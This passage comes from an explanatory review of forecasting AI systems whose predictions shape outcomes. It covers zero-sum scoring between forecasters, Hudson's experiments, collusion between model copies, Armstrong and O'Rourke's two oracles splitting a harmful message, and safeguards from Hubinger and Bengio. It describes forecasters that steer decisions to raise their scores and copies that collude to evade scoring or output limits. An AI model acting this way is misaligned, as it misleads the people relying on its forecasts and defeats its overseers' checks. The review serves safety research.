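|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | A | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 5% | 5% | B | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who lies alone can't change the decision and loses points. If both lie, either can gain 0.30 by switching to the honest forecast, so the arrangement in the last row is unstable. Exaggerating B's chances also fails, because if both forecasters gave B a 90% chance, the company would launch it, and either could win by reporting 10%.

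The main theorem is that with at least two forecasters, a zero-sum score and the optimistic rule, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option it would have preferred had it known the truth, and all forecasts for that option are honest, though forecasts for the other options may be somewhat wrong. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and maximises its own score, and that the decision-maker follows the rule even when the forecasts conflict.

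The optimistic rule can be hard to follow, because it ignores the more pessimistic forecaster. Hudson proves that averaging two forecasters' predictions also works if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average enough, so several need to act together. The decision-maker can also pick a forecaster at random and follow its advice.

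The method can handle a long list of options because the company can repeatedly split the list in half and compare the halves, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 marketing plans. But each option has to be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast about each restaurant without saying what they would order there, so the forecaster could still influence their choice of meal.

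Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this result must be zero-sum, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. However, the group-relative baseline comes close to creating them by accident. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. In a group of G rollouts, this gives 1 − 1/G times the difference between that rollout's reward and the average reward of the others, which is Hudson's formula apart from a constant factor. The baseline can therefore cancel the incentive to exaggerate when several rollouts share one outcome.

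This kind of competition also helps with ordinary published forecasts. Suppose one forecaster publishes its prediction, and a rival sees it and answers in secret. If the public forecast in the sales example is 100%, the rival can say 80%, the true chance after publication, and win by 0.04. The public forecaster does best by predicting the fixed point, 2/3. But in the bank example, public forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all tie with the rival's, so competition makes the forecast accurate but doesn't prevent the bank run.

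### How well the competition works

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the toy world of eight actions and eight outcomes, where networks trained without it had learned to steer a simulated decision-maker. One version scored a network against an identical copy of itself. The other switched off random parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts.

Networks trained without competition made the most accurate forecasts for the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. A network scored better by keeping the decision-maker away from actions it forecast badly, so nothing corrected those forecasts. Both zero-sum versions kept improving on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. These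 results are encouraging, but the networks were tiny and the world was artificial.

The theory has a gap when forecasters have different information. Suppose the first forecaster knows the true chances for products A and B, while the second wrongly puts them at 50% and 55%. If the first forecaster is honest, the company launches A, and the forecaster wins by only 0.01 because its rival was nearly right about A. If the first forecaster falsely rates A at 5%, the company launches B, and the forecaster wins by 0.20. It gains by steering the company to the product its rival knows less about. This happens whether the company uses the optimistic rule or takes an average.

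Hudson leaves this case open and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. The version with slightly different forecasts supports this a little, since small disagreements did not produce dishonesty. But random disagreements are a mild test, because two research agents that had read different documents could disagree much more, and each might know where the other was weak.

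Using copies of one model narrows the information gap but might let them collude. Because the scores add up to zero, two copies can't both gain by cooperating, but they don't lose by it either. Both earn zero whether they both tell the truth or both rate A at 5%. They will report honestly only if each is willing to expose the other's false report for an extra 0.30. A copy that expects the other to match whatever it reports won't expect that gain.

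During training, the algorithm can enforce the competition by holding the rival copy's forecast fixed while it updates the network, as Hudson did. This rewards an honest deviation regardless of what the model believes about the other copy. Nothing enforces the competition after training, and a capable model that had learned to pursue its score might realise that its copies think alike.

Collusion is more dangerous if the copies also have goals outside the game. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles, each limited to 5 bits because longer messages might be dangerous. If the operators read both answers before scoring either, each oracle can supply half of a harmful 10-bit message. A zero-sum score doesn't deter this if both oracles would gain more from the message than they could win from each other. The operators can prevent it by scoring and shutting down the first oracle before consulting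 the second, but only if the question splits into parts they can check separately.

### Asking about a world without the forecast

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, look for a safeguard in how users word their questions. They imagine a very capable language model that predicts what the world would look like under conditions its users describe. If the model predicts that a share price will fall, its readers may sell and cause the fall. Hubinger and colleagues don't think investors' good sense would prevent this, because each investor who expects a fall is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer the price to rise.

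Their first proposal is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its answer. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer a strange reason for nobody seeing the answer, such as a hostile AI having taken over, and then predict what happens in that world. People could provide an innocent explanation by committing in advance to ignore the answer whenever a quantum random number generator produces a certain value. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but it changes the question rather than the reward.

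The model could still suspect that someone had tampered with the generator. Other AI systems might also work out what the unread answer would have been and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the question would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI.

Another proposed safeguard is to ask the model only about the past, which its answers can't change. The safest period runs from the end of the model's training data to its creation. Even then, the model has information about one later event, its own creation, and its answers may favour histories that lead to it. This approach could help with research questions, but it can't forecast future events such as next quarter's sales.

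Ideally, the model would never consider how its answer affects the chance of that answer being right. Hubinger and colleagues call this consequence-blindness, and it is close to what consequence-invariant training is meant to produce. They find consequence-blindness hard to define because a forecast can have effects through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through the questions people ask next. They also doubt that ordinary training would reliably favour it.

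Some of these dangers seem remote for a sales forecaster, because "Assume that no distributor sees this forecast" describes an ordinary situation that could arise without a hostile AI. The simpler weakness is that a model that pursues its score on the published outcome would still gain by ignoring the instruction.

### Checks before a forecast goes out

The remaining safeguards separate predicting from publishing. Bengio and colleagues treat a released forecast as an intervention, an action that changes the future but is not evidence about the past. For example, when a trusted analyst announces a 90% chance of a bank run, readers get evidence that the bank is already in trouble. Operators who set the published number to 90% themselves get no such evidence, so they should ask only how depositors would react.

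The program that decides what to publish looks for a fixed point. When there are several, Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, it would publish 10% rather than 60% or 90%. This is still a choice about what should happen to the bank, but the operators make it openly. Hubinger and colleagues warn against moving that choice into the reward, because rewarding a model for forecasts that lead to desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent.

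If there is no fixed point, the program can publish the number that comes closest to being one. This can give a bad result, as in the Covid example, where the closest number is 50% and publishing it permits the epidemic. Publishing the two conditional forecasts would be more accurate and more useful.

A guardrail then decides whether to release the forecast at all. For a harmful event H, Bengio and colleagues calculate

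added risk = logit P(H | publish q) − logit P(H | publish nothing)

where logit P is ln(P / (1 − P)), and a negative result counts as zero. The system withholds the forecast if the added risk reaches a set threshold. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run if nothing is published. A forecast of 60% would add 1.8 and one of 90% would add 3.6, while a forecast of 10% would reduce the risk. With a threshold of 0.5, only the last could go out.

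The guardrail compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing, so it works best when publishing nothing is safe. It would not block the 50% Covid forecast, because an epidemic would also follow if nothing were published. Small risks can also accumulate. If twenty forecasts each added 0.1 to the log-odds of the same disaster, its probability could rise from 1% to about 7% without any single forecast reaching the threshold. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget but leave the details to future work. The guardrail also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A forecaster with the goal of causing a bank run could understate the risk, so the check is weakest against a model that already has goals.

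To remove the incentive, the company has to leave published forecasts out of training. Waiting before training isn't enough, because if the company publishes a forecast in January and rewards it in June, the reward still includes any benefit from the forecast's influence. Once the sales figures are known, a new training run can use the same questions as archive questions, and the model makes new forecasts that nobody has acted on. Delaying publication is more effective. If distributors must place their orders by 1 March, a forecast released on 2 March can't affect those orders.

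None of these scoring methods removes the incentive for a forecaster that can act in secret. A zero-sum score, like the group-relative baseline, rewards a forecaster for placing trades that only its own forecast takes into account. Restricting the forecaster to read-only tools prevents such trades but somewhat reduces its access to live news.

### What developers use now

Developers mostly use the safeguards that are easy to adopt, and they adopted them for reasons other than removing the incentive. Most published training runs use archived outcomes, AlphaBet has read-only tools, and many systems subtract a group-relative baseline. FutureWorld in effect seals all its live forecasts, but its developers describe this as a way to handle delayed rewards.

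Alexander reports that FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts as a feature. Customers want these forecasts to help them make decisions, but when forecasts are used this way, a forecaster gains by misrepresenting an option so that customers avoid it. A model trained only on past decisions has not been rewarded for doing this. The risk would grow if a company began to reward its model for accuracy about the options that customers chose on its advice.

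Random sealing, deliberate zero-sum scoring, audited choices among fixed points and harm checks on individual forecasts still appear to be only proposals. Zero-sum scoring looks the easiest to add, since a developer who already samples several rollouts for each question could score them on the same outcome without dividing the rewards by their spread.
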